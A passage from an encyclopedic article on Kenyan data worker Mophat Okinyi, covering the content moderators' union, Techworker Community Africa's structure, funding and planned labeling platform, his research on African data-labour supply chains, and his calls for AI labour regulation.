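Okinyi was one of several founders of the union; TIME says he "helped to start" it. In *Data Workers Organizing*, a 2024 documentary in which Okinyi appears, Mathenge traces the union to working conditions at Sama. The film's website lists Mathenge as a co-founder and says he wanted an umbrella organization for content moderators and tech workers in Africa. By September 2024 Okinyi was the union's chairperson, and TIME credited him with overseeing its growth to more than 400 workers at several companies.

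The union's 400 members were more than double the number at its launch, but still few compared with the industry's workforce. Sama's redundancies of April 2026 alone affected almost three times as many people. With so few members spread over several employers, the union probably had a majority at few of them, if any, and so had little power to press for better pay. It was better placed to gather testimony and attract press attention.

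In Sowetan's *African content moderators push Big Tech on rights* (2023), a Sama spokesperson said the company had "applauded" the news of the union's formation, had policies to support freedom of association and would "happily engage" with a workers' group. By then Sama no longer employed content moderators, so the promise to engage would have required little of it unless the union also recruited its data labelers.

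In September 2024, sixteen months after the union's launch, Okinyi was still trying to register it under Kenya's *Labour Relations Act* (2007). TIME attributed the delay to Kenya's slow bureaucracy. It is unclear whether the union has since been registered or whether Okinyi still chairs it.

Short contracts probably also made it difficult to recruit members, who could lose their jobs soon after joining. Workers who feared their contracts wouldn't be renewed had a reason to stay away. Some workers also alleged direct interference. James Oyange Odhiambo, who had moderated TikTok videos at Majorel, accused TikTok and Majorel of interfering with freedom of association, among other violations, in a demand letter that Mwananchi describes. TikTok replied that it had never employed him, directly or through Majorel, and that he had sent the letter to the wrong company.

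## Techworker Community Africa and Okinyi's work since 2024

While the union waited for registration, Okinyi built up a second organization, TCA. As a non-governmental organization, it can train workers and campaign for them, but it can't make an employer negotiate. In Kenya, a registered union can do that once a simple majority of a firm's eligible employees have joined, and any agreement between the union and the firm is binding on the firm. However, TCA can help anyone, including students and freelancers who have no employer to bargain with.

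African Tech Workers Rising, a group of content moderators and data labelers, takes the union approach. According to UNI Global Union's *Organizing for justice in the digital supply chain*, it wants a binding, sector-wide agreement that commits tech companies to living wages, safe jobs and the right to organize. In an interview for CERECK's *AI, digital colonialism & social mobilization in Africa* (2024), Okinyi said he was organizing tech workers with the Communication Workers Union of Kenya and UNI, an international federation of unions, while also running TCA.

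### Founding and legal form

TIME reported in September 2024 that Okinyi had founded Techworker Community Africa (TCA) that year with his "meager savings". In *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Okinyi (2024) wrote that "we decided to create" TCA because of problems at Remotasks, a labeling platform that closed its Kenyan accounts in March 2024. Taken literally, the two accounts put the founding between March and early September, though the group may have existed informally before then. TCA's press page lists coverage from 2023 but not the TIME profile, so the founders probably put the page together before September 2024. The website gives no registration date.

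Techworker Community Africa (TCA) lists five founders on its website: Okinyi, his former team leader Richard Mathenge, Kings Korodi, Ogallo Albert and Terry Mghoi. Okinyi usually calls himself "founder and CEO", but "co-founder and chief executive" would be more accurate.

TCA's legal form is less clear. The founders say they formed an NGO, a for-profit data agency and a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), a type of group whose members usually vote on decisions under rules written into blockchain software. The website doesn't explain how the three are related or which of them are registered in Kenya. TCA asks the public for donations and also sells services to companies, but a donor can't tell from the website whether the charity and the business keep separate accounts.

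### Training, advice and campaigning

Okinyi told TIME that the biggest problem was that "workers are not informed of their rights", and TCA's first aim is to teach those rights to workers and students. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux et al., 2026) supports his claim, reporting that outsourcing firms had never given the moderators it studied copies of their employment contracts or non-disclosure agreements. But TCA has not published how many people it has trained, when, or what it taught them. The content moderators' union lists Okinyi as its "educational trainer coordinator", so he probably teaches workers, though perhaps for the union rather than TCA.

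TCA also aims to help workers avoid precarious short contracts. Advice alone can achieve little, because a worker who turns down a one-month contract needs another job. TCA therefore tries to connect workers with better-paid labeling jobs, but it has not reported placing anyone in one.

The third aim is better pay and mental-health support. Techworker Community Africa says on its home page that its NGO offers psychological support, but it does not name any counselors or say how many people have used the service. Kauna Malgwi, Okinyi's colleague in the union, has written a proposal for mental-health care for data workers, but she published it through the union.

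TCA's campaigning is slightly better documented. In March 2025, Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, a Nigerian who moderated TikTok content for the outsourcing firm Teleperformance, died in Nairobi in circumstances that remained unclear. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) names TCA among the organizations whose activists came together after her death, but doesn't describe what each of them did.

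Fairwork also names the Data Labelers Association, a separate Kenyan organization that is easy to confuse with TCA but is not part of Okinyi's work. Joan Kinyua, Michael Geoffrey Asia and Ephantus Kanyugi started it, according to BehanBox's *Data Work Under Big Tech Is a Form of Modern Slavery* (2026). Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Data Labelers Association* (2025) gives 2025 as its founding year. Kinyua was its first president.

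### Size and funding

TCA says it has more than 4,000 people, while CERECK's introduction to its interview with Okinyi gives the number as more than 400. The lower figure is probably for the union, which had 400 workers according to a TIME report three months earlier. TCA doesn't say whether its 4,000 are paying members, people it has trained or names on a mailing list. Its sales material also offers clients teams of "1 to 4000+". The figure is more likely to count people who have expressed interest than workers ready to start, since 4,000 is more than three times the number of workers Sama laid off in 2026.

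Techworker Community Africa's known sources of support are Okinyi's savings, small donations and a few partners. The organization says in its *FAQs* that it distributes PayPal donations among its 4,000 people, so a $10,000 donation would come to $2.50 each. The same page credits four supporters, OtherPowers, Reliabl AI, Vocal Culture Garden and SUPERRR Lab, but doesn't specify what they contributed.

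SUPERRR Lab is also linked to one of the main sources on TCA, a magazine interview with Okinyi about the organization's plans. *Letter from the Editors*, by Mojez, Wako and Kloiber, names SUPERRR Lab, Siasa Place and Foxglove as publishers of the magazine. The interview is therefore good evidence of what Okinyi intended, but it was not a test of what TCA had achieved.

### The plan for a direct-work platform

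In that interview, Okinyi told Ding that TCA was developing a labeling platform for "clients who don't want to exploit people". He argued that labelers earn so little because their work comes through an outsourcing firm, which acts as a middleman. If clients sent work directly to the platform, more of the fee could go to the workers.

The OpenAI contract shows how much room there might be. OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour, of which a junior labeler took home less than $1.50. Suppose a client paid a platform the same fee, and the platform paid labelers $5 an hour before tax. If it also employed one quality analyst at $7 an hour for every three labelers and one team leader at $9 an hour for every ten, the fee for each hour of labeling would divide as follows.

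| Use of the fee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Labeler | $5.00 |
| Share of the analyst's pay | $2.33 |
| Share of the team leader's pay | $0.90 |
| Everything else | $4.27 |

In this invented example, labelers earn, before tax, more than three times what Sama's labelers took home. "Everything else" has to cover finding clients, handling payments, protecting clients' data, counseling, computers and idle time between projects. Okinyi's argument is therefore partly right, because a cheaper or less profitable intermediary could pay much better than Sama did, but it couldn't pass on the whole $12.50.

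Techworker Community Africa (TCA) already offers to do much of an outsourcing firm's job. TCA's *Services* advertises labeling, content moderation and customer service, and also promises to check labels for errors, compare the work of different labelers and give them feedback. Clients contact TCA's "onboarding team", have a 30-minute meeting and receive a project plan, rather than hiring workers directly. TCA would thus replace one middleman with another, and workers would gain only if it kept less of the fee or ran more cheaply. It has published neither its prices nor its wages, and its promise to clients to work "affordably" may be hard to combine with better pay.

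Okinyi's research on Remotasks gives another reason for caution. Remotasks, which belongs to the American company Scale AI, gave tasks online to freelancers who were not employed by an outsourcing firm. Okinyi had worked for it and recorded interviews with others who had lost their accounts. In December 2023 AirTM, the service that paid them, announced an investigation into money earned through Remotasks. It later froze workers' accounts, said they had obtained the money improperly and returned it to Remotasks. On March 9, 2024, Remotasks permanently closed the workers' accounts.

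The workers also complained of unfair pay, biased automated checks on their work and rates that depended on where they lived. Okinyi did not include a reply from Remotasks or test AirTM's allegation, so his account gives only one side. Still, it shows that a platform can operate without an outsourcing firm and leave workers with even less protection than Sama's employees had. TCA would need clear rules on payment and account closures to avoid the same problems.

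The platform does not appear to have launched. TCA's website, which has a 2025 copyright notice, shows no client login, price list or named customer, and there is no public record of a launch by December 2026.

### Research with the union

Okinyi's best-documented work since 2024 is research. From August 2024 to March 2025, he and four other union members met weekly with staff of PersonalData.IO, a data-rights organization. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2025), which Okinyi co-authored, reports the results. The union members shared what they knew about employers, helped write a questionnaire and sent it to their contacts, while the academics did the statistical analysis.

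According to the paper, Okinyi worked at Sama from 2019 to 2022, as both a data labeler and a quality analyst. He had therefore been there for about two years when the OpenAI contract began.

The group identified 17 firms that do data work, with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries and clients mostly in North America and Europe. Their map is more useful for showing where firms operate than how large they are. It lists Africashore as having 3,047,956 employees, which is almost certainly a mistake because it would make the company larger than Walmart.

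The questionnaire drew 81 responses, though not everyone answered every question. The main findings on working conditions were:

- 15 of 63 respondents had contracts shorter than three months, 14 of them at Sama, and another seven had no contract at all;
- 38 of 62 worked more than eight hours a day, while only 27 of 61 had contracts for such long days;
- 47 of 58 earned $500 a month or less;
- 52 of 63 feared reprisals for speaking up.

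The pay figure comes from adding up the paper's salary bands. Pidoux and colleagues give 42, apparently because they left out the five people who earned less than $100. They call the survey exploratory and do not claim it represents the whole industry. The union recruited the respondents, 67 of the 81 were unemployed, and most of those who named an employer had worked at Sama. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer. This bias is less likely to explain the figures on contract length, which depend less on opinion and match what Fairwork's researchers found at Sama.

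A second study, which Okinyi also co-wrote, relied on companies' own documents. European data protection law lets people request a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them. Tighanimine and colleagues helped moderators in Kenya and Nigeria use this right to obtain their contracts and non-disclosure agreements. In four cases, they found that the contracts did not tell workers what the job would involve. This supports the complaint Okinyi and his fellow petitioners made about their own contracts in 2023, though the study covers moderators rather than workers on the OpenAI project.

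The method could help many other workers, but it is unclear which companies the law covers. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that it applies whenever a company moves personal data into or out of the European Union. The law's text is narrower, covering organizations that have an establishment in the EU, offer goods or services to people there, or monitor their behavior. A request to Teleperformance, a French company, therefore has a stronger legal basis than one to an American firm with no European office.

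### Public recognition and film

TIME put Okinyi on its TIME100 AI list on September 5, 2024. According to TIME (2024), its editors and correspondents chose the list by interviewing sources and consulting people from the previous year's list, and 91 of the names were new. Mathenge had been on the 2023 list, and Malgwi was on the 2024 list with Okinyi. The listing brought attention to African data workers, but it didn't involve a published assessment of TCA's results.

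Okinyi also appears in *Ghost in the Machine*, Valerie Veatch's documentary about AI. He later joined Veatch and Mathenge for an online panel on Sundance Collab, the Sundance Institute's learning site, along with data worker and organizer Krystal Kauffman and researcher Milagros Miceli. They discussed the making of the film and the international labor behind AI.

### The changes he asks for

Okinyi wants AI companies to disclose who does their data work and under what conditions, support workers properly, and submit to laws that are enforced. Disclosure would have made a difference on the OpenAI contract, where some labelers did not at first know who the client was. He also wants Africans to help write AI laws. He told Ding that the European Union had regulated AI although "most of this work is done in Africa". That overstates Africa's share, since companies also send much data work to countries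 such as India and Venezuela, but his argument depends only on many of the workers being African. *Africa's data workers are being exploited by foreign tech firms*, a 2025 article he co-wrote in The African Mirror, calls for outsourcing rules across Africa, penalties for firms that break labor standards, better social protection and public naming of bad employers. The article concedes that firms might move to countries with laxer laws, which is one reason to want continent-wide rules. It also welcomes Kenya's 2024 business laws bill but does not discuss the protection the bill would give foreign clients.
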